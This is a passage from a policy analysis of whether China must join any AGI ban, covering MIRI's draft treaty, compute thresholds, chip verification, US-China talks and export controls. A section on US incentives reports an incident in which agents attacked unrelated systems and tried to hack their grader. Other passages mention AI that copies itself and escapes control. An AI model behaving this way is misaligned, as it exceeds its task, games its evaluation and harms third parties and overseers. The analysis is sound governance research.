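| Sabotage and strikes | Could delay projects, at the risk of war | Work only if the attacker can find them | Have to be repeated against ever smaller targets |
| Sanctions and threats | Might lead the government to participate | Depend on how hard the government searches | Have to continue for as long as the ban |
| Pivotal act | Works only if the leader can prevent or withstand retaliation | Could work with surveillance everywhere | Could work if the AI stays under control |

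Once developers in China have enough compute to train AGI, nobody can keep preventing them from doing so without the Chinese government's participation, willing or coerced, except through war or overwhelming technical superiority.

The exception for war is narrow. Bombing would delay builders less and less as costs fell and they dispersed. A foreign power could search buildings and question staff for decades only by occupying the country or installing a government that did these things for it. The fourth premise would then still be true, because whoever governed the territory would be doing the policing.

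The qualified claim is also much weaker for small states without nuclear weapons, because an attacker might be able to destroy their few data centers without risking a catastrophic war. Barnett warns that outside pressure might still not be enough if such a state had already acquired many untracked chips.

Overwhelming superiority is harder to rule out, since nobody knows what a superintelligence could do. But a government could use this exception only after building the kind of system whose spread it wanted to prevent. That may be acceptable to someone who wants the United States to be the only country with AGI, but it doesn't help someone who wants nobody to build AGI until people know how to control it.

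What counts as "acceptable" in the fifth premise also depends on what a government fears most. Leaders who thought a rival's AGI was merely dangerous would not accept a serious risk of nuclear war to gain a year, but leaders who expected it to kill everyone might, particularly if they thought researchers could use that year to solve alignment.

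## What a regime with the rival inside it must control

Even if China agreed to stop builders on its territory, that might not prevent AGI. The most detailed plan for a regime that includes China is the draft treaty Scher and colleagues published at MIRI in November 2025. It would halt AI development before anyone built AGI able to automate AI research, and could last for decades. The draft looks strong against large, known developers but is much weaker against secret state programs, small groups and the research that keeps making training cheaper.

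### The draft agreement

The United States and China would form an Executive Council, which other powerful states could join later. The council could act only by consensus, and either country could veto decisions of the technical body that runs the regime from day to day. The rules for training depend on the size of the run:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
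| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve it in writing, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The last rule exists because 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP already existed by mid-2025. Many have open weights, so governments can't recall them, but governments can try to stop anyone from improving these models much.

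These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times the maximum compute they allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI through hardware. Four of them, including the one with these limits, ban training above a stated amount of compute, and the other three set that amount higher, at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP.

Each member state would have 120 days to find every group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, inspected site. Owners could keep their chips and use them remotely, but they would have to give 14 days' notice before moving any. Inspectors would watch owners destroy old chips. The limit of 16 fits the training rules because Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

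Inspectors would also follow new chips from the factory to the data center, and factories they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to each other but not to states outside the agreement. Sales of chipmaking machines, even between members, would need the council's consent, because a state that left the agreement could keep using the machines for years.

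A state could leave after 12 months' notice but would first have to surrender or disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. If it refused, the draft allows sanctions, sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes. Striking China under the treaty would carry the same risk of nuclear war as striking it without one.

Scher and colleagues accept, in the version they presented at a 2026 conference, that the agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would forgo some benefits of better AI, and the United States would give up its lead. Inspections could expose secrets, and governments could abuse some of the new powers. But they argue that racing to superintelligence would be worse.

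### Limits that have to keep falling

Falling training costs make China's participation necessary, but they also weaken any agreement China joins. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by two-thirds each year, the size limit for unmonitored clusters must fall at the same rate to give the same protection. The alternative is to slow the research that makes training cheaper.

The table shows how long the 16-chip limit would take to fall to one chip, and how much compute today's methods would need to match a 10²⁴ FLOP run made two years from now.

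| Yearly fall in compute needed | Limit falls from 16 chips to one | Equivalent of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5× | 6.8 years | 2.3 × 10²⁴ |
| 3× | 2.5 years | 9 × 10²⁴ |
| 10× | 1.2 years | 10²⁶ |
| 60× | 8 months | 3.6 × 10²⁷ |

If the limit fell below one H100 chip, the rules would begin to reach private homes. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, an H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most home computers. Scher and colleagues conclude that, at threefold progress, only a "draconian" regime could last more than a few years.

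The draft's limits were based on the methods of mid-2025, about 16 months ago. If algorithms have improved threefold a year since then, the same protection would now require a ban above roughly 2 × 10²³ FLOP and a limit of about four unmonitored chips. If they have improved tenfold a year, the ban would have to start at 5 × 10²² FLOP, and even one unmonitored H100 would be too many. The draft allowed some margin for better algorithms, so the limits may not need to fall that far. But Magic has since matched a leading Chinese base model with around 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, well inside the range the draft permits with approval.

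In such a case, the approved list of methods matters more than the compute limit. Inspectors could refuse a run like Magic's for using new techniques even though it was under the compute limit, but no inspector would be there to refuse the same run on a hidden cluster.

Besides steady progress, a single invention could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold, which equals nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. An approach to AI that doesn't rely on large amounts of computation could have the same effect as another such invention.

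### Restricting research

The draft therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. It also restricts research on distributed training, better AI chips, better ways of making them, and kinds of AI other than machine learning. The technical body would allow some of this work under supervision and ban the rest. States would have to stop people from funding, teaching or publishing banned research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, would remain legal.

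Limiting researchers' access to chips would be less intrusive, but it probably wouldn't work by itself. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) examined 36 pretraining advances used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each one, it used the original paper to estimate the total compute behind the published experiments and the speed of the hardware.

About half of the 36 advances would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. A cap on total compute at the level used to train GPT-2 would also have allowed about half. The researchers who invented the transformer used one machine with eight older Nvidia chips and about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Nine of the advances needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation, though some needed a lot of hardware to test.

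All of this is well within what the draft leaves unmonitored. GPT-2's training took roughly 10²¹ FLOP, a tenth of the draft's approval threshold. A legal cluster of 16 H100s could perform that much computation in less than a day.

The study may understate how much compute research needs, because it omits failed experiments and most of the later work that tested the ideas at larger scale. But researchers with fewer chips would probably have used them more carefully. Compute caps could also matter more in the future, because the compute behind new methods, excluding those that needed almost none, grew about 2.5-fold a year. If that growth continued, the typical advance in 2028 would need 10²⁴ FLOP and about 1,000 H100s.

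### Checking what researchers do

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to check that a country is obeying limits on research. Whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work are probably the most useful for finding secret projects. Governments could pay whistleblowers, as the American financial regulator does. It gives them 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid more than $2 billion since 2010. The draft treaty would also offer them and their families asylum, which might matter most to people in China, where exposing a state secret is especially dangerous.

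At companies that declare their work, AI tools could search code and experiment logs for banned research and pass on only what inspectors need to know. Inspectors could also look for unfamiliar methods in any training run on monitored chips. A secret group could still invent a method on a small cluster, but it couldn't use it in a large data center without revealing it to inspectors. Monitoring training runs seems to be one of the better ideas on the list, because many methods that work in small experiments fail in large ones.

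The number of people to watch is manageable for now. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. Most would probably obey a ban. Scher guesses that total research effort would fall to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. If progress were proportional to effort, a cut to 10% would slow the yearly fall in required compute from tenfold to about 1.3-fold. The real slowdown would probably be smaller, since research tends to have diminishing returns and the researchers who carried on would be the most determined.

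However, these checks are designed for human researchers, and companies are already automating parts of their work. A secret project today needs both experts and chips. Once AI can do the research, a project will need only chips and a capable model, with no experts who could blow the whistle or be missed at conferences. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem and is unsure how well countries could verify limits on research.

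The objection about freedom of inquiry is also serious. A ban on every approach to AI beyond machine learning would cover ideas nobody has had yet, and officials would have to judge in advance where each might lead. Since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the United States has treated nuclear weapons information as secret from the moment anyone creates it, but American courts have never settled whether that is constitutional. The draft's notes suggest that severe penalties, if they proved necessary, could be modeled on the same act, which allowed the death penalty for disclosures with treasonous intent.

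Scher warns that governments could use the checks to carry out political repression, conduct excessive surveillance or suppress legitimate research. That risk is greatest where courts and the press are weak, and China would enforce the rules on its own scientists. Narrow definitions and independent review would help, but a definition narrow enough to protect most computer scientists might also fail to cover research that leads to the next breakthrough like the transformer.

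### Checking a distrustful rival

Inspectors have to verify that chips at declared sites are used within the rules, track new chips to those sites, and find undeclared chips. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as the permitted amount of compute shrinks.

**Declared sites.** Inspectors could use cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared job to check the result. Software has identified AI training from such measurements with 95% accuracy, according to Ansari, but researchers haven't properly tested it against operators who try to disguise their work. As a last resort, inspectors could have the chips switched off and check that they stayed off. This would be reliable but expensive, because companies would also lose the use of existing AI.

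Chips that report on their own use would need fewer inspectors, but each country would suspect the other of building in a back door. In *Part III* of a series on this kind of hardware, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest passing every output through two security processors, one designed by each side. If the two disagreed, the chip would lock. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. Examining one in every thousand would give them a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

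A similar method could show that a company is using the same model that inspectors tested. The chip would calculate a digital fingerprint of the model during testing and again in use, and sign each fingerprint with a secret key. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes basic tests of this kind as nearly solved in theory, but says existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states.

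**Hidden chips.** Koopmanschap and Barten start from an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. With more work they could probably trace much of the rest, but about a million might still be unaccounted for.

Satellites mainly help detect large sites. A data center with 10,000 H100s usually has cooling towers that look out of place on a building of its size. A data center with 1,000 H100s has the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container. In one test, a program that searched satellite images recognized every data center above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones.

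Those results assume nobody is trying to hide the building. If a government tried to hide one, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders couldn't rule out a site with 10,000 or even 100,000 H100s, though the larger one would be difficult to conceal. In a year, 100,000 H100s at 40% of capacity could perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, more than twice the estimate for Grok 4. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) looks at hiding data centers under the sea, though it isn't clear that anyone could build underwater sites big enough for frontier training.

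The draft lets the technical body use more automated checks and send fewer foreign visitors to sensitive military sites. Armed forces would find this easier to accept, but it gives the technical body the least access to the places where a government would most naturally hide a program.

The draft allows challenge inspections of suspicious sites, with access within 24 hours and up to 20 inspections a year in each country. But the Executive Council has to approve each one by consensus, so China or the United States could block an inspection on its own territory. A veto would be a warning sign, although a government might also use one to protect an ordinary military secret. The Chemical Weapons Convention is stricter on paper, since a member can't refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever requested one.

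### What the nuclear treaties show

The United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections while they deeply distrusted each other. Under the START I treaty of 1991, they carried out hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years and shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted in test flights. Under an earlier treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors could watch the gates of certain factories for 13 years, weigh large vehicles as they left, and sometimes x-ray them. Inspectors also used neutron measurements to tell one kind of missile from another.

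*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that both sides' experts could check such physical measurements against objective standards. No comparable measurement shows whether an AI model is dangerous. The MIRI draft partly avoids this problem by limiting chips and training compute, which inspectors can measure. Factory inspections should therefore carry over fairly well to AI chips.

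The larger difference is that a ban on AGI can survive much less cheating than a nuclear treaty can. START I allowed each side 6,000 warheads, so a few dozen hidden ones would hardly have changed the balance, but a single hidden training run could defeat a ban on AGI. The nuclear treaties are good evidence that rivals will let each other's inspectors in, but not that inspectors can find everything.

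### What governments can't undo

Barnett identifies 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

| Reversal | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI, or large gains from letting models reason longer; the training, release or independent spread of a dangerous model |
| Difficult | Untracked chips; chip production in many places; distributed training; failed limits on research; dependence on AI; a more divided world or a war between the great powers |
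| Possible | Tampering with chip monitoring; the political influence of AI companies; refusal to accept inspections; weak enforcement |

Beijing could decide within a week to accept inspections, but the training methods that researchers had published while it was refusing would remain public.

A regime based on controlling training also fails once somebody has trained a dangerous model, because the model can run on a few chips, possibly far fewer than the draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents allows. Governments would then have to monitor even the smallest useful clusters to detect dangerous work or ensure that the clusters run only approved models.

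Deleting the model wouldn't reassure anyone, because its developer could have kept a copy, perhaps one extracted from supposedly secure hardware. Aarne and Petrie note that a thief might need to compromise only one device. Random testing that would probably detect a batch of 1,000 compromised devices would have a 0.1% chance of detecting the problem if only one were compromised.

How bad this would be depends on who had copies. If only a small group did, police might be able to seize the copies, though they could never prove they had found them all. Barnett thinks that if the developer had published the weights, it could become effectively impossible to stop people from using the model. A model that could copy itself and find its own computers would be even harder to stop. He cites a RAND report that discusses shutting down the internet or destroying electronics with high-altitude electromagnetic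 pulses, and doubts that even these measures would be enough.

Chip controls would still limit how many copies of an AGI a small group could run, but that wouldn't help much if one copy could design a pathogen.

China therefore has to join before anyone trains the first dangerous model, even if small clusters are still far too weak to train one. An American company could train that first model as easily as a Chinese one. The model could also come before AGI, because Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it can substantially help to build a more dangerous one. When Scher and colleagues wrote their draft, they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could do that. Companies are now automating more of their research, so a regime that began today would probably have to monitor how people use the best models as well as how they train new ones.

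### How many states have to join

At first, the regime must include the countries with the most computing power and the countries that make the chips. Taiwan is among them, although Beijing doesn't recognize it as a state. The draft's notes suggest copying the arrangement under which Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections without belonging to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

As training a dangerous system takes less compute, more countries must take part in the regime, because each eventually has enough chips on its territory to train one. Assuming neither country gained any chips, a country with a hundredth of China's computing power would reach that point about four years after China if the compute needed fell threefold a year, two years after if it fell tenfold a year, and a little over one year after if it fell 60-fold a year.

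The number of possible sites grows too. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with more than 10 megawatts of power, enough for 10,000 H100s. Between 10,000 and 30,000 have more than 0.1 megawatts, enough for 100 H100s. Most of these data centers don't hold many AI chips, but they are spread across far more countries than today's frontier developers.

In a reply to critics, MIRI argues that a coalition could succeed without every country if it controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible while a dangerous training run needs thousands of new chips. It becomes less plausible as countries become able to do such a run with chips they already own, since the coalition would then have to keep up its pressure on a growing number of states.

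In 2025, Scher and colleagues estimated that a pause would gain around six months if the United States stopped alone, and a couple of years if China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere. The six-month estimate still looks reasonable, since the best Chinese models remain only months behind the best public American ones. But after catching up, Chinese developers would still have to go beyond the frontier to build AGI, with less compute and no newer American models to learn from, so a US-only pause might delay AGI by more than six months.

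If the estimate of a couple of years refers to a third country matching today's public models, it now looks too long, because anyone can download a leading Chinese model. It may still be about right for building something more dangerous, particularly if Washington and Beijing stopped selling chips to countries that hadn't joined the agreement. But further training of a downloaded model takes far less compute than training one from scratch, and nobody outside the agreement would have to obey the draft's limit on such training.

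## Whether the rival would join, and what export controls do to its incentives

The MIRI draft would need both China and the United States to sign, but neither government is calling for a halt to AI development. Critics say China will never agree to one. The United States may be just as hard to persuade, and its agreement matters as much because an American company could train the first dangerous model.

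### What China would gain and lose

Chinese leaders already say that people must keep control of AI. When Xi Jinping met Donald Trump in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, he called on both countries to do so and to coordinate against AI safety risks, according to *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua. Speeches are weak evidence of intent, but the concern fits the Communist Party's interests, because a party that tolerates no rival center of power has good reason to fear an AI that nobody controls. It already requires security assessments for chatbots that could influence public opinion, and AGI could threaten political stability far more than a chatbot, for example by putting millions of people out of work.

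The American lead gives China another reason to join. A government that expects to lose a race should welcome its end, particularly if the winner might dominate everyone else. In the estimate discussed earlier, Delaney gave a 70% chance that China sees a US monopoly on superintelligence as posing that risk.

But a country that is behind may also refuse limits until it has caught up, and China has done this with nuclear weapons. In 2020 it declined to join American and Russian arms talks, saying its arsenal was far smaller than theirs. In 1996 it signed the treaty banning nuclear tests less than two months after finishing its own last test, when a ban would restrict it much less. If Beijing treated AI the same way, it would sign only once Chinese developers had reached the frontier, which could be too late.

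The level of the limits therefore matters a great deal to China. A freeze on today's largest training runs would preserve the American lead. The MIRI draft treats the two countries more equally because its limit is much lower, too low for either country's leading developers to work within. But American companies could presumably keep using the stronger models they already have.

Inspections are a harder problem because an inspector who can confirm that a data center isn't training AGI may also learn what the center is used for. Chinese officials could therefore easily regard inspections as spying, and American officials would have the same worry about Chinese inspectors.

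China also objects to rules made by a small group of countries. In September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI, though China was willing to keep talking to the United States, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In November, when asked about an American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains, spokesperson Mao Ning said that nobody should draw ideological lines in AI or form closed, exclusive groups, according to Zeng's *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* (2026). A UN process could make a regime more legitimate, but it probably wouldn't produce one before training costs fell much further.

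### What the United States would gain and lose

The Trump administration's main reason to refuse is that it thinks it is winning. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he warned in Shenzhen that regulation could hamper innovation. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterward that keeping the American lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That defense might work against cyberattacks but looks much weaker against engineered pathogens or an AI that escapes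 control.

Accidents at American companies are a reason for the United States to accept limits on its own AI development. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, describes an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including some at the AI company Hugging Face, and tried to hack the program that was grading them. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over computers across the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Only American limits could protect the United States from an American swarm, and those limits would be easier to accept if China had the same ones.

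### Why the leader may be harder to persuade

A rough calculation shows how a lead pushes the two governments in opposite directions. All the numbers are invented. Suppose that winning the race is worth 100 to a government, a lasting agreement is worth 50, and losing the race or suffering an AI catastrophe is worth nothing. If the other side secretly breaks the agreement, that counts as losing. A government then does better by joining if

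50 × (1 − chance the other side cheats) > 100 × chance of winning × (1 − risk of catastrophe)

The table shows how high each government must think the risk of catastrophe is before joining becomes the better choice, assuming the United States has a 70% chance of winning and China has a 30% chance.

| Chance the other side cheats | China joins if the risk is above | The United States joins if the risk is above |
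|---|---|---|
| 0% | Any level | 29% |
| 20% | Any level | 43% |
| 50% | 17% | 64% |

Better verification and evidence that AGI is dangerous both make the two governments more willing to join. Export controls that raised the American chance of winning to 80% would give China more reason to join but the United States less. With a 20% chance of cheating, the United States would join only if it put the risk of catastrophe at 50% or more, up from 43%.

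The calculation leaves out a lot. Chinese leaders may think their chances are better than 30%, or may find second place tolerable. China's refusal in 2020 shows that the weaker side does not always want limits. Still, the table suggests that asking only whether China would join overlooks half the problem.

### The Washington and Shenzhen meetings

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, and AI became a regular subject. After a three-day summit in Washington in September, both governments announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with a session due in November. Associated Press' *China and the U.S. agree* (2026) says the summit produced no major breakthroughs. The American statement calls the talks the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), but "Super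 Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI in general.

The announced terms do not limit training runs, chips or research. An incident channel is useful after something has gone wrong. On November 17, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

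Some Chinese commentators wanted more. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposed that the two countries first agree on what counts as a serious risk or a serious loss of control, then settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report them. A person involved in the Chinese negotiations told the account that time had been very short in September, so both sides planned to take up specific questions in November.

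Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent likewise said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But the main AI result he announced afterward was that Trump and Xi had agreed that people should always be involved in major military decisions. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes Xi's general call for human control but no such military pledge. Joe Biden and Xi had already agreed in 2024 that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. A broader pledge would be welcome, but it would cover how armies use AI and would not limit what developers build.

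On November 24, five days after the leaders met, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the next session of the dialogue as due that month. In it, Gilad Abiri suggests that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system, since incident reports come too late to prevent the incident. That would be a step toward limits, though a system can also do harm inside the company before its release.

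The AI talks are fragile because they are tied to trade. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). This link makes it easier to exchange a concession on AI for one on tariffs or chips, but a quarrel over tariffs could also end the AI talks. The leaders extended their trade truce by only two months in September, and its future seems to depend on another meeting in Miami in mid-December.

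Wang Zichen, of the Beijing think tank Center for China and Globalization, was more hopeful. He told the Associated Press that the emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management suggested an effort to make stability last. The incident channel's terms are modest, but if each government regularly heard about AI systems escaping control in the other country, both might raise their estimates of the danger. In the calculation above, a higher estimate moves the United States toward joining.

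### Restraint without an agreement

China might also stop its AGI developers for its own reasons. Beijing has often overruled Chinese companies' commercial interests, as when it banned Bitcoin mining and pressed AI developers to buy domestic chips instead of better American ones. Rendall and colleagues don't think China is yet intent on racing to superintelligence, and a government that isn't racing gives up less by holding its companies back.

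The country that is behind gives up the least by adopting a ban alone. Beijing could forbid systems that Chinese developers can't yet build. It would lose almost nothing until those developers caught up, and it could learn from American accidents in the meantime. But such a ban would be weak evidence of what China would do once its developers could build those systems. If American companies kept advancing, China would give up more every month by keeping the ban, and the pressure to drop it would grow.

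Governments can also cooperate informally, without a treaty. At the September summit the United States welcomed China's decision to add export controls on two more chemicals used to make fentanyl, and both governments pointed to recent arrests. China was policing private companies on its own territory on an issue Washington cared about, while the two countries bargained over tariffs. This is a decent precedent for participation without an AI treaty, but China gave up no power by controlling fentanyl chemicals, and AGI might add more to its power than anything else.

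### Controls as leverage and as an obstacle

Export controls help negotiators in three ways. They delay the date when China can train a dangerous system, which leaves more time to reach an agreement. They keep chips scarce, so fewer Chinese companies can train frontier models and Beijing has fewer to police. They also let Washington offer China more chips in exchange for an agreement, which would not be possible if China could already buy as many as it wanted.

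The case against export controls is that they lead China to see every limit as hostile. After four years of American rules meant to hold back its AI industry, Beijing could easily take a proposal to cap training compute as another attempt to do so. China has also learned to use export controls itself. In 2025 it answered American tariffs with controls on rare earths, and in September 2026 Washington was still asking for supplies to recover.

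In November, three days before Trump and Xi met, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's remote access to chips, according to AsiaOne. Xi still attended and called for coordination on AI safety. Washington then put Megaspeed and other Southeast Asian companies on its export blacklist, as Caixin reported on November 24. This is a small test, but it suggests that controls don't prevent talks, though Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained open after the meeting. Talking requires very little of China, but admitting American inspectors would take much more trust, and years of controls could do the most damage at that stage.

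Chinese leaders would have much less reason to see the cap as a trick to keep their country behind if the United States accepted the same limits. The U.S. government would like this part of the agreement least, since American companies would also have to stop their largest training runs and Chinese inspectors would visit American data centers.

### When a concession on chips is worth most

American chips are worth most to China while it can't make enough of its own. Suppose Washington allowed China to buy chips equal to 2 million H100s a year, or about 9% of Nvidia's 2026 output. Huawei will make about 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026, so with the purchase China would have more than three times as much computing power as Huawei alone would supply that year. In the optimistic scenario for 2030, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million, and the same purchase would add only 11% to 17%.

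The last two columns of the table express the gain as the time China would otherwise have to wait for better algorithms to give it the same advantage. The last row assumes Nvidia makes 100 million H100-equivalents a year, roughly its projected output for 2028.

| Chips sold to China each year | Added to Huawei's output | Time gained at 3× progress | Time gained at 10× progress |
|---|---|---|---|
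| 2 million, in 2026 | 230% | 13 months | 6 months |
| 2 million, in 2030 | 11–17% | 1–2 months | Under 1 month |
| 9% of Nvidia's output, in 2030 | 50–75% | 4–6 months | 2–3 months |

Washington could therefore lose leverage more slowly by offering China a share of a growing supply, but even that offer would be worth less than half as much as one made today. Meanwhile, China's participation becomes more valuable to the United States as training costs fall, so Washington's bargaining position weakens with each year of delay.

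It may already be too late for some chips. Bessent said that China had ordered few H200s, the best chips it can buy with a license, because it was trying to build its own. He thinks China is still many years behind. Chatham House doubts that chip controls are the best thing to bargain with.

Other concessions would be worth more to China. Its shortage of high-bandwidth memory will probably ease by 2028, so foreign memory would be most attractive now. But Huawei would put that memory in Chinese chips that Americans couldn't track. Renting China chips in foreign data centers looks safer, because the supplier can withdraw access if China breaks the deal. However, Beijing would probably refuse to give up anything permanent in return for access it could lose.

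Any of these concessions would help Chinese developers train stronger systems sooner. An American government that cares about nonproliferation should therefore ask for something that makes later policing easier, such as a complete register of China's AI chips, before it hands over more computing power. Waiting also has some advantages, since verification methods may improve and another serious accident could make both governments more afraid of AGI. But it would be rash to count on an accident that changes minds without doing lasting harm.

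### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Amodei wants to keep the controls and negotiate at the same time. His September essay argues that AI companies must slow down, because AI has begun to speed up its own development and safety work can't keep pace. He proposes three steps, which governments and companies need not take strictly in order:

- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments.
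- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with help from their governments where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei describes the last step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls". He praises the new incident channel and proposes American legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement.

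Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger, and says coordinated pacing could provide this time without giving up the American lead. He isn't proposing nonproliferation. He considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also believes companies can build it safely.

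Without China's participation, the time democracies can gain by slowing down depends on their lead. If American developers slow to half speed while Chinese developers continue at full speed, the Chinese developers catch up after twice the original lead. By then, the Americans have delayed their progress by the length of that lead. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total delay would be the same. If export controls hold Chinese developers to 80% of their former speed, the gain is larger.

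| American lead | Delay gained if China continues at full speed | Delay gained if controls slow China to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 5 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 10 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 20 months |

Amodei's insistence on controls makes sense in this light. To get his year or two without China, the United States would need both a lead near the top of the 6 to 12 months he estimated for cyber capabilities in May and controls that slow Chinese developers down. Chinese progress might also slow if there were fewer new American models to copy. But the lead is gone by the end in every row of the table, so a lasting slowdown could preserve the American advantage only if China also held back.

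Amodei also has a commercial interest in the controls, because they hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors. His call for companies like his own to slow down is harder to explain by commercial interest, although Anthropic would lose less from a slowdown if its American rivals had to slow down too.

His plan conflicts with the Trump administration's position, since Trump opposes global rules and Bessent treats the lead as the main protection. MIRI's researchers reject it because they think slowing down isn't enough when nobody knows how to control superintelligence. Their draft treaty starts with the United States and China, while his plan leaves China until last. Beijing objects for a different reason, since an agreement among democracies that also keeps chips from China is very close to the closed, ideological group that Mao Ning criticized.

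The order of the steps is the weakest part of the plan. Democracies could set up evaluators and common standards fairly quickly, and a working system would give Washington something concrete to offer China. But if they spent several years perfecting it first, they would enter the talks with a smaller lead, and the chips they could offer to sell would be less valuable. Amodei says the steps need not come in order, so negotiations with China could begin now.
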